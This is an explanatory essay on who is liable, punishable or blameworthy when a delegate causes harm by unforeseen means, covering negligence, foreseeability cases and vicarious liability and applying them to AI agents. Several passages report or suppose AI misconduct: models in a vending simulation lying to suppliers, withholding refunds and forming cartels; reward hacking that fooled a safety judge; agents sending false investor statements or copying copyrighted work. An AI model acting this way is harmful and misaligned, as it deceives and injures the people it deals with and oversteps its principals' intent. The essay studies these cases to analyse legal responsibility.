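# Responsibility for harms caused by means a delegator did not foresee

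## Delegation, unforeseen means and three kinds of responsibility

To delegate is to hand a task to someone else and leave at least part of the method open. Clients delegate to lawyers, shipowners to captains, shopkeepers to accountants, and a growing number of people delegate to software. Delegation spares the delegator from working out how to do the task, so the task may be done in a harmful way that the delegator never pictured. Civil courts, criminal courts and moral philosophers have each developed ways to decide who is responsible for such harm, and they often hold different people responsible.

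The delegator is the person, body or AI system that hands over the task. The intermediary is the person, company or machine that chooses the method and carries out the task. The means are how the intermediary does the work, as distinct from the goal the delegator set.

A builder has finished a £4,000 job, and the customer will not pay. She hires a debt collection agency and tells it to get the money, expecting it to send letters, make phone calls and perhaps bring a court claim. Instead, the agency sends a collector to the customer's home one evening, who tells him that his car might be damaged and that he might be hurt. The customer pays the next morning. The builder's goal of recovering a debt was lawful, but the agency achieved it through threats that she had not ordered or imagined.

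The delegate could also be a program instead of an agency. A shop owner gives an AI system access to the shop's prices and email, and one goal, to raise profit. Profit rises, but two months later the owner learns that the system has been quoting invented rival offers to suppliers and refusing every refund request. No programmer wrote those methods into it. The owner had thought to forbid selling below cost, but not either of these.

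Something close to this has happened in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes what three new models did with $500 and that goal. Claude Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customers their refunds. An older model, Claude Opus 5, had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games in which it competed with other models.

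No real supplier lost anything. A model could score well without misconduct. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied and averaged $9,235. The models had the same goal, so someone who knew only the goal could not have predicted which methods they would use.

### Approving a search instead of a plan

The shop's program is an optimiser, a process that searches possible actions for those that score best on a set goal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) divides an optimiser into a search space, which is the set of options open to it, and an algorithm for searching them. A metric supplies the scores. Harm to a supplier or a customer affects the result only if someone has built it into the metric or removed the harmful options from the search space.

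The search space is usually far too big to read through. A shop with twenty products and ten possible prices for each has 10²⁰ possible price lists, and prices are the simple part. The emails that a program could send to a supplier have no practical limit. (A language model told to make money searches more loosely than a textbook algorithm, by reasoning and trial, but whoever approves it is in much the same position.)

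This is why approving an optimiser differs from approving a plan. If the agency had sent the builder a plan (two letters, a phone call, then a court claim), she could have read it and struck out any step. An overseer is a human with authority to approve, refuse or stop what an AI system does. When the system is about to start an optimiser, the overseer can see the goal and the limits but not the steps, because the optimiser finds its method only after it has been approved.

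Engineers routinely work this way. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of AI agents as designers of computer hardware, describes the classic arrangement, in which a human defines the range of designs and the simulator that scores them, and a method then searches for a better design. The paper warns against overstating the autonomy of such a search, because humans may have supplied the objective, the permitted choices and the feedback. This matters for responsibility because the approver, despite not picking the method, often has a good deal of say over what the search can reach and what it rewards.

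People use optimisers partly because they find solutions nobody expected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits powerful search with Go strategies that overturned centuries of human intuition and with new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and calls the process "agnostic to human intent". The same kind of search also produced the failures the paper collects. One search that rewarded horizontal movement arrived at falling over, because a fall produces a lot of horizontal movement. Another was supposed to find prompts that would break a chatbot's safety rules, but found prompts that fooled the judge scoring the attempts. Computer scientists use the term reward hacking for results like these, which meet the goal as written but not its purpose.

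An unexpected method does not settle whether anyone did wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an unexpected strategy does not imply an unacceptable outcome. The strategy may meet every requirement its designers had in mind, or it may score well because they left out a constraint. The paper adds that a more capable system can find ways around a poor criterion that a weaker system would have missed. An overseer who relies on last year's limits because nothing went wrong last year therefore has less protection than it seems.

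An AI system can also be the delegator. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) describes AI agents that are instructed to write their own optimiser program, run it within set bounds, inspect the results and improve the program from turn to turn. A human who approves such an agent is two steps removed from the method, since the agent chooses the search program and that program produces the answer. Other systems delegate parts of their task to further agents, called sub-agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was innocent, and the user may not know that the ScraperBots exist. Mukherjee and Chang note that by 2026 commercial tools for programmers routinely started teams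 of sub-agents.

In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) interviews Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that divides one task among thousands of sub-agents, so that by the end no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

### Who pays, who is punished, who deserves reproach

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. Civil liability concerns who must pay for the harm, usually by compensating the person who suffered it. Criminal guilt concerns whom the state may punish. Moral blame concerns who deserves reproach, which doesn't require a court's decision. Civil and criminal cases also have different standards of proof. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that a civil claimant typically has to prove causation on the balance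 of probabilities, while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

In the builder's case, the three kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose the agency's directors had banned threats and trained their staff properly. Suppose also that the builder had heard from a friend that the agency's people were frightening, liked that, and asked no questions. The collector is guilty of a crime, because he made the threats and meant to. The agency will probably have to compensate the customer even though its directors did nothing wrong, since the law often makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability). The builder may well pay nothing and face no charge, depending on how much she suspected, but she still deserves some moral blame, as does the collector.

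If a program takes the collector's place, a human can still be made to pay for the harm and be blamed for it, but it is much less clear that anyone can be convicted.

### Negligence

Most civil claims over unforeseen means rest on negligence, which is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, lists five elements of negligence, and a claimant must prove all five.

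- Duty: the defendant had an obligation to take reasonable care towards the claimant.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- Factual cause: but for that failure, the claimant would not have suffered the injury.
- Proximate cause: the injury is close enough to what made the conduct careless for the law to charge it to the defendant.
- Injury: the claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law recognises.

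Some courts cover the same content with four elements by treating cause "in fact and in law" as one element. UBC Wiki explains that Canada's Supreme Court does this.

Proximate cause depends on foreseeability. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* states the test as whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type, though courts can disagree about what counts as the same type. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter, describes a house painter who has a mishap with a bucket above a parked car. If the car's owner has a heart attack as a result, the painter is probably not liable for it.

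Breach is an odd element to apply to a delegator, because any carelessness lies in decisions made before the harmful act. The builder threatened nobody, so if she was careless, it was in choosing the agency, instructing it or checking on it. A shop owner could be careless in choosing the program, setting its limits or monitoring it. Either could be careless in these ways without having foreseen the method.

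Both kinds of cause are harder to prove when the intermediary is an AI system. The Law Commission points out that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, a claimant may struggle to show that better training or testing would have prevented it. Defendants may also argue that the output was an intervening event that broke the chain between their conduct and the harm, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

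### The ladder of mental states, and strict liability

Criminal guilt usually depends on what was in the defendant's mind. Much American thinking on this starts from the *Model Penal Code*, a draft statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to borrow from. Under the code, with one exception, a person is guilty only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the four in that order, from most to least culpable, and says the drafters meant them to replace words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning.

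The builder could stand on any rung. She acts with purpose if she hires the agency so that someone will frighten her customer. She acts with knowledge if she would rather have no threats but is practically certain that the agency will make them. She is reckless if she is aware of a serious and unjustified risk of threats and goes ahead anyway. And she is negligent if the risk never crosses her mind, though it would have crossed a reasonable person's. (Criminal negligence under the Code takes a gross departure from ordinary care, so the same lapse can be enough to make someone pay and too little to make them a criminal.)

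The important distinction is between recklessness and negligence, because it depends on awareness. A delegator who never pictured the means neither intended them nor knew of them. The delegator may still have been reckless, if they saw a risk of something similar, or negligent, but negligence is not enough for many serious offences.

The Law Commission considers a case in which a company lets an AI system write to investors on its own, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The system has learned that false statements bring in more money. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular false statement, so a prosecutor would have to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecutor cannot show this, there is no crime, although the investors have lost just as much.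 However, a company that has read Andon Labs' results would find it hard to claim that it had not thought of the risk.

Strict liability does not require fault. The keeper of a dangerous animal or the maker of a defective product, for example, may be liable despite taking due care. The exception in the *Model Penal Code* is a strict liability provision, but it is mostly confined to minor offences, and strict liability is far more common in civil law. Vicarious liability differs because it still requires someone, such as the collector, to have done wrong.

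Strict liability is appealing when the means were unforeseen because the injured person need not prove that the delegator should have foreseen the harm. Critics object that it takes money from people who may have done everything right. Its defenders reply that someone has to bear the loss. According to the Law Commission, one purpose of product liability law is to put the loss on those best able to reduce the harm and to insure against it. This argument concerns who should pay, and gives no reason to punish or reproach them.

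### Why a claim must reach a human or a company

The collector can go to prison, but nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, because AI systems have no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI in current law as mere property, and cite statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that rule out personhood for it. In their example, the copyright owners therefore have no claim against CreatorBot or the ScraperBots. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the *Restatement* qualifies this with "at present".

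For now, a claim has to be brought against a human or a company, but that could change. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expected the option to come up more often as the technology improves.

Responsibility for harm caused by an AI system could fall on several parties. One firm develops the system and another deploys it, but other firms may have prepared the training data, adapted the model to a specific job or sold the finished product. None of them clearly controls the system. In the Law Commission's example of a diagnostic system, the hospital can switch it off at any moment but may have had little influence on its design, while the company that prepared the data shaped how it works but has no contact with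 patients.

There may be no one to hold responsible. Lawyers speak of a liability gap when no person or company is legally liable, and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. The Law Commission is not very concerned about liability gaps in themselves. Many harms that humans do to one another lead to no damages and no conviction, and the Commission would ask of any gap whether leaving it open defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

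## The Wagon Mound oil fire: which harms count as foreseeable

On 30 October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil and made no attempt to disperse it. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where a ship repairer, Morts Dock, had welders working on a vessel called the *Corrimal*. Morts Dock's manager stopped the welding and asked the oil company whose wharf the *Wagon Mound* was using whether it was safe to continue. The company's answer matched his own belief that furnace oil would not burn on open water, so he sent the welders back. On 1 November hot metal from the wharf fell on some cotton waste floating in the oil. The burning cotton set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships.

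The crew's carelessness created a foreseeable risk of a mess, but it also caused a fire. Whether that is enough to create liability for the fire is a question of proximate cause, and the fire produced two leading cases on that question.

Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, the company that had chartered the ship and was legally responsible for its crew. The case reached the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia. Its 1961 decision, *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, is known as *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*. The trial judge had found that the crew did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. A reasonable engineer would have expected the oil to foul the neighbours' property. It had congealed on Morts Dock's slipways, but that damage was minor and Morts Dock made no claim for it.

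### From direct harm to foreseeable harm

Under the law at the time, Morts Dock had a good case, and it won in the Australian courts. The leading authority was *Re Polemis*, a 1921 decision of the English Court of Appeal. Workers unloading a ship at Casablanca had carelessly let a plank fall into the hold, where petrol vapour had collected. The plank struck a spark that ignited the vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship, a loss of nearly £200,000. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected the falling plank to cause a spark, although some damage to the ship, such as a dent, was foreseeable. The court held the charterers liable for the whole ship, on the principle that a careless person must pay for all the direct consequences of their carelessness, foreseeable or not.

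The Privy Council rejected this rule. Viscount Simonds, who delivered its judgment, thought it unjust to hold a person liable for any disaster that followed directly from a slight act of carelessness, when anyone would have expected only trivial damage. It held that a defendant should pay only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Morts Dock lost because the fire was not foreseeable, although the fouling of its slipways was. English courts do not have to follow Privy Council decisions, but they have followed this one.

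The owners of the two ships also sued, and they won. The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (decided 1966, reported 1967) concerned the same oil and fire. The trial judge had awarded the owners £80,000 and £1,000. This time the evidence was that a ship's engineer would have known that furnace oil on water could catch fire, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that this was enough. A reasonable person may ignore a very small risk for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it, but the crew had no reason to let the oil run. According to e-lawresources' summary of the decision, *The Wagon Mound No.2*, the harm was unlikely but serious, and it would have cost nothing to prevent.

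The same fire was found unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other, which Lord Reid explained by the claimants' different tactical positions. If Morts Dock had tried to prove that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, Overseas Tankship could have replied that Morts Dock's own manager should have foreseen it too, since he had let his men weld above the oil. At that time in New South Wales, a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. The shipowners had done no welding, so they were free to present evidence that the fire was foreseeable.

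The second case matters to delegators because it separates "foreseeable" from "likely". A delegator's claim that a harmful method seemed very improbable is not a defence by itself. The court will also ask whether the risk was real and what the delegator would have had to give up to avoid it.

### Expected injuries that arrive by an unexpected route

Fouling and fire are plainly different kinds of damage. Cases are harder when the injury is of the expected kind but happens in a way nobody expected.

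In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a canvas shelter over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, where its paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone who leaves lit lamps within children's reach should expect burns, and it did not matter that the lamp had caused them in a surprising way.

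A year later, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* reached the opposite result. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten cyanide at about 800°C. The splash hurt nobody. But a minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically and released water from it. The water turned to steam and threw molten liquid out of the vat, burning Doughty, who was standing nearby. Factories had used such covers for about twenty years without anyone discovering the danger. Doughty's lawyers relied on *Hughes*, arguing that burns from a splash were foreseeable and that the same liquid had burned their client. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the eruption as a variety of splash and rejected his claim.

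Lawyers take these cases to mean that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its exact mechanism and extent need not be. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip, the burn set off a cancer to which he was already prone, and he died. His employer had to pay for the death because it should have foreseen the burn.

The American test, harm of the same general type, works similarly, and judges can evidently find a harm foreseeable even when it came about in a very surprising way. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim may fail, but the injured person won the case cited there. A collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger, and the court thought the injury foreseeable. In another case that Abungu cites, a taxi hit a building and loosened a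 stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court found that foreseeable as well.

The kind-and-manner rule removes a delegator's most natural excuse, that she did not foresee the particular form the harm took. The builder whose debt collector threatened her customer may truthfully say that she never imagined a threat to damage a car, but this does not excuse her if she should have foreseen intimidation.

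### How broadly to describe the harm

The rule's weakness is that there is no settled way to decide what counts as a kind of harm. In *Hughes* the Lords described the harm as burns from a paraffin lamp. If they had called it injury by explosion, as the Scottish judges had, the boy would have lost. In *Doughty* the plaintiff would have won if the judges had described the harm as burns from molten cyanide, but they described it as an eruption caused by an unknown chemical change.

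One way to reconcile the two cases is to note that the lamp in *Hughes* was a known source of danger that behaved unpredictably, whereas nobody in *Doughty* knew that the cover was dangerous. This distinction is sensible, but it does not fully reconcile them, since everyone in the factory knew that the liquid in the vat was dangerous.

Courts have continued to disagree about how broadly to describe the foreseeable harm. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left a rotting boat on its land. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them, paralysing him. The Court of Appeal thought a reasonable council would have foreseen a different accident, in which children fell through the planks. In 2000 the House of Lords preferred a wider description, that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt, and the boy won. Abungu cites *Hughes* and *Jolley* as examples of UK courts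 favouring claimants who have suffered personal injury. That tendency may explain more of the outcomes than reasoning about kinds of harm does, although it does not explain *Doughty*.

We have the same freedom in describing the harm from an AI accident. Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. To fill in the details, suppose the hospital has told the agent to complete as many operations as possible each week. The agent finds in the records that long operations tend to overrun and cause cancellations, so it keeps postponing them, including this patient's. Here are three true descriptions of the death.

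| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A death that occurred because the agent linked long operations to cancellations in this hospital's records and kept postponing one patient | Almost certainly not |
| A death that occurred because a scheduling agent put an urgent patient behind less urgent ones | Yes, since this is among the first things that could go wrong with a scheduler |
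| A personal injury from the malfunction of an AI agent | Always |

The developer wins under the first description. Under the second and third, the harm counts as foreseeable, and the dispute becomes whether the developer took reasonable care. The facts of the accident don't determine which description is correct, so each side will argue for the one that suits it. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the specific chain of events.

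American courts differ on what must be foreseeable. Abungu relies on the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction in 2011. When deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, roughly equal shares of courts looked for foreseeable harm, foreseeable harm to the particular claimant, a foreseeable risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examined the particular injury in the case, and only a handful consistently considered a general range of harm. Abungu says that little has changed since.

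### Who decides, and which risks count

It also matters at what stage of a case foreseeability comes up. The classic disagreement about this arose in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked his parcel onto the rails. It held fireworks, which exploded, and scales some distance along the platform fell and injured Helen Palsgraf.

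Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing so far away. If the guards had wronged anyone, it was the man with the parcel. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes everyone else a duty to avoid unreasonable risks, and that Palsgraf's distance from the parcel was relevant to proximate cause rather than duty.

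A judge decides duty as a question of law and can dismiss the case before trial, while a jury usually decides proximate cause. A developer that persuades a judge to treat an unusual accident as a question of duty may therefore never have to explain to a jury how it tested its product. According to Abungu, Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from duty altogether, but the great majority of states have not. Kentucky moved towards general categories of harm in 2013, largely because its judges had been dismissing too many claims early.

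Foreseeability has a third role, in breach, where it is less demanding. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, but they have to pay for very different harms.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk that she might shoot someone, and an equally heavy unloaded object would also have broken it.

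This test, often called the risk standard, gives a court a basis for choosing how to describe the harm. The claimant has to say what precaution the defendant should have taken and which danger it was meant to avert, and the harm has to be an instance of that danger. If the builder was careless to hire an agency with a reputation for frightening people, she was careless because of the risk of intimidation, and a threat to a car is an instance of that risk. If the collector had instead backed his van into the customer's fence, the damage would have been unrelated to the risk that made her choice of agency careless.

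The risk standard makes it especially hard for someone who starts an optimiser to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. The shop owner told a program to raise profit and set no limit on lying. If that was careless, it was because the program might find a profitable deception. The owner could not have listed the deceptions in advance, but that unpredictability is part of the risk, so any particular deception, such as an invented rival offer or a forged invoice, still falls within it. The owner can still offer a different defence, that starting the program was reasonable.

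### The plea that the causal path was new

Some legal scholars think the foreseeability test will fail for AI. Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that AI models act on patterns too complex for any human to visualise. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to. Others, including Mark Chinen, add that a system that keeps adapting by itself breaks the link between any human decision and the eventual harm.

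In a lawsuit, a defendant would make this point by arguing that the causal path was new. In Abungu's hospital example, the developer would argue that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. Abungu thinks this argument could succeed before trial in states where courts examine the details of an accident when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty.

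Abungu replies that the developer created the unpredictability. The argument draws on Andrew Selbst and colleagues' idea of how engineers simplify. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and chooses to leave out where the water and beans come from. This is an abstraction, and AI developers make similar "abstraction choices". They choose large neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect, because the large networks perform better. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own strategies, instead of specifying what it will do in each situation. Abungu argues that a company that made these choices for performance should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability to avoid responsibility.

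Abungu considers several objections. One is that opacity is a property of complex systems and would exist whatever the developers wanted. Abungu answers that developers choose to build systems that complex. Another is that AI companies invest heavily in research to make their models understandable. Abungu regards this research as an attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. A third is that the whole industry builds models this way, but courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

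The transparent alternatives that Abungu names, such as decision trees and systems of fixed rules, cannot do most of what AI agents do, so developers must often choose between releasing an unpredictable agent and releasing none. Abungu also accepts that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. A developer's choice to accept a risk therefore does not show that the developer was careless. The choice is a better reason to make developers pay for harm regardless of fault.

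Abungu also points to cases in which a defendant's conduct had deprived the claimant of evidence and the court shifted the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a Californian hotel pool. The hotel had not provided a lifeguard, so nobody saw it happen, and the court required the hotel to prove that this failure had not caused the deaths. The comparison with an opaque AI system is a good one, but an important difference is that the hotel had already broken a safety law, while Abungu wants to help claimants before they have shown that the developer did anything wrong.

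### Abungu's reform and the category approach

Abungu's proposed reform has three parts.

1. Courts should keep the existing law wherever it already treats foreseeability generously. Oregon, for example, in effect presumes it when deciding on duty.
2. Courts that examine the details of the accident at the duty stage, as New York's do, should use a broad category instead. They should treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) States such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons displace it, should accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, for instance where national security is at stake.
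3. Juries should go on examining the details when they decide on breach and proximate cause.

Under this scheme, the heart patient's family would establish a duty without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error, but they would still have to prove carelessness.

The reform is narrower than the argument for it. It covers only personal injury, so it would not help a real supplier who lost money to an AI system's invented offers, like those in Andon Labs' simulation. It also applies only to claims against developers, so the existing rules still govern claims against the hospital that set the agent its goal, even though the hospital is the delegator in the ordinary sense.

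Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that developers should in principle be strictly liable, with some exceptions, for the harm their agents cause, and that current law falls short of this. But Herbosch thinks the foreseeability requirement remains workable for both developers and deployers of AI. Negligence has only ever required that the category of harm be foreseeable, and AI's unpredictability concerns the precise harm. Everyone knows that an AI agent will sometimes make errors. They also know roughly what the errors will lead to, because current systems perform specific tasks. For example, a self-driving car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may miss a tumour. A court can therefore decide whether relying on such a system was a reasonable risk, as it would with any other risk. Herbosch suspects that people who disagree exaggerate how different AI is from earlier technology.

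The legal scholar Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause. As Abungu reports it, Weil would have judges hold a developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. This is close to what the Lords did in *Hughes*. The main difference is that Abungu relaxes the foreseeability test when a judge decides duty, while Weil relaxes it at proximate cause. Weil's choice has the advantage of dealing with the developer's argument that the harm came about in a new way, which a jury would hear at that stage. Under Abungu's reform, a family that got past the judge on duty could still lose to that argument.

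### If some harm is always foreseeable

All three proposals describe the harm more broadly, and a broad enough description makes the foreseeability test worthless. Anyone can foresee that an AI agent will do some harm to somebody. If a claimant has to show only that, the test excludes nothing, and the law nearly returns to the rule in *Re Polemis*.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a related objection to dropping foreseeability from duty. They argue that making people pay for unforeseeable harms will not make them more careful, because nobody can take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers could take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. The second reply is persuasive, because a developer can require human approval for some of an agent's actions without knowing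 which error the agent will make.

The objection applies to Abungu's category at the duty stage, since it is hard to think of a personal injury from an AI agent that would fall outside misuse, misalignment and malfunction. Abungu accepts this and relies on breach and proximate cause to limit liability. Herbosch's category excludes more because it is based on the agent's task. For example, delaying patients is a foreseeable harm from a scheduling agent, but a court would not have to treat poisoning them as foreseeable too.

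That works only while systems have narrow tasks. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous or more general AI might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable, but treats this as a future problem, though it now seems to be a current one. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that the same model may write software, do research and serve customers. Because the model has no single task, its developer cannot use the task to predict the category of harm, although the deployer usually can. A shop owner, for example, knows that the program sets prices and writes to suppliers, so the obvious harms are unfair prices and dishonest emails. In negligence claims, the category test may therefore be stricter on those who deploy general-purpose agents than on those who build them.

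The risk standard answers the objection best. Suppose the hospital agent's developer never tested whether it would respect medical urgency. A death from delayed surgery is then an instance of the danger that testing would have addressed, however strange the agent's reasons for the delay. If the agent's late-night notifications startled a patient who fell out of bed, that would also be "some harm" from an AI agent, but it would be unrelated to the missing tests. So foreseeability still excludes some harms. But liability now depends mostly on breach, and the claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

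Claimants may find it very difficult to prove that a harm was foreseeable, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unintuitive ways. The companies that create AI systems could learn a good deal by testing them, but they have little incentive to. In practice, a company may gain quite a lot by remaining ignorant. Although a court considers what a reasonable developer would have known, somebody still has to show what the tests would have found. Rane proposes that courts start with presumptions against the creators, who could rebut them by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour and letting independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses.

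Ramakrishnan worries about the same incentive and warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. One proposed remedy is a malfunction doctrine. It would apply when a model does something that would closely resemble a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that plainly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant could then go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness and without reconstructing how the model arrived at its method.

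In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of the argument, Weil identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortcomings of current law and, like Herbosch, favours strict liability. Claimants would then not have to identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take. Courts would still have to decide how to describe the harm, because they generally limit strict liability to harm from the danger that justifies it. For example, a tiger's keeper must pay if the tiger mauls a visitor, but not if a visitor trips over it while it is asleep.

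## The drunken sailor and the drydock: when an employer answers for an employee

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs at work, which is close to strict liability. The doctrine is hardest to apply when the employee did something nobody would have predicted. The best-known American case of this kind concerns a drunken sailor.

In February 1963 the *Tamaroa*, a US Coast Guard ship, entered a floating drydock in Brooklyn's Gowanus Canal for repairs. A floating drydock rises when workers pump water out of its tanks and sinks when they let water in. The crew still lived aboard, and to reach the ship they had to walk along the top of a dock wall, past the wheels that controlled the valves. Just after midnight on 14 March, a seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave and turned three of the wheels about twenty times each. He mumbled to one shipmate that he had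 "turned some valves", but the man took it for a joke, and another shipmate walked away from him. About forty minutes later the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall of the sinking dock. The crew had got off in time. Ira S. Bushey & Sons, which owned the dock, sued the United States for $750,000, and the government sued Bushey for twice as much.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, the trial judge, Weinstein (1967), considered whether anyone other than Lane had been at fault. The officers had never told the crew to leave Bushey's equipment alone, and when Lane came aboard drunk, nobody checked what he had been doing. But Lane had a spotless record, and Weinstein doubted that any reasonable precaution would have stopped him. He did not think officers should have to lead sailors back to the ship by the hand. Bushey could therefore win only if the government had to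 pay for Lane's own wrong.

An employer pays for an employee's wrong only if it fell within the "scope of employment". Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* sets out a definition that American courts have long used, from the 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. It has four conditions:

- The conduct is of the kind that the employee's job involves.
- It happens substantially within the authorised time and place.
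- The employee acts at least partly to serve the employer.
- If the employee deliberately uses force on someone, the employer could have expected it.

An act can meet these conditions even if it is a crime or the employer had forbidden it. Lawyers call the third condition the purpose test or motive test, and Lane's act plainly failed it. No one could explain how he might have thought that turning the wheels served the Coast Guard.

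### Risks characteristic of an enterprise

The government still lost. Judge Henry Friendly wrote the appeals court's opinion in 1968, and Witt's *Modern Strict Liability?* uses it to introduce law students to liability without fault.

Friendly thought courts had been applying the purpose test in a highly artificial way. In an earlier case, a drunken boatswain had knocked a sailor out of his bunk, told him to get to work and kept fighting. Judge Learned Hand concluded that the boatswain might have believed he was acting in the ship's interest. Friendly saw no sense in a rule that lets one drunken sailor's victim recover but not another's, but he would not pretend that Lane had been serving his employer.

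Weinstein had wanted to abandon the purpose test on policy grounds, which Friendly also rejected. Friendly thought making shipowners pay might do little to prevent such accidents, because the drydock's owner was better placed to prevent them by fitting locks to the valves. Most modern drydocks already had such locks. He also thought the government's ability to pay the damages was not enough to justify making it liable. He relied instead on what he called a deeply rooted sentiment, that "a business enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents" characteristic of its activities. People take their carelessness, high spirits and tempers to work, so an enterprise that brings them together should expect the harm that results.

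Friendly's standard requires less foresight than negligence does. In a negligence case, the claimant must show a risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. Friendly required only that the activity would, in the long run, produce accidents of this general kind despite every reasonable precaution. Anyone who houses a crew in someone else's drydock should expect returning sailors to damage it now and then, and it made no difference that nobody could have predicted that a sailor would open the valves. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, notes that Friendly took this standard from workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault.

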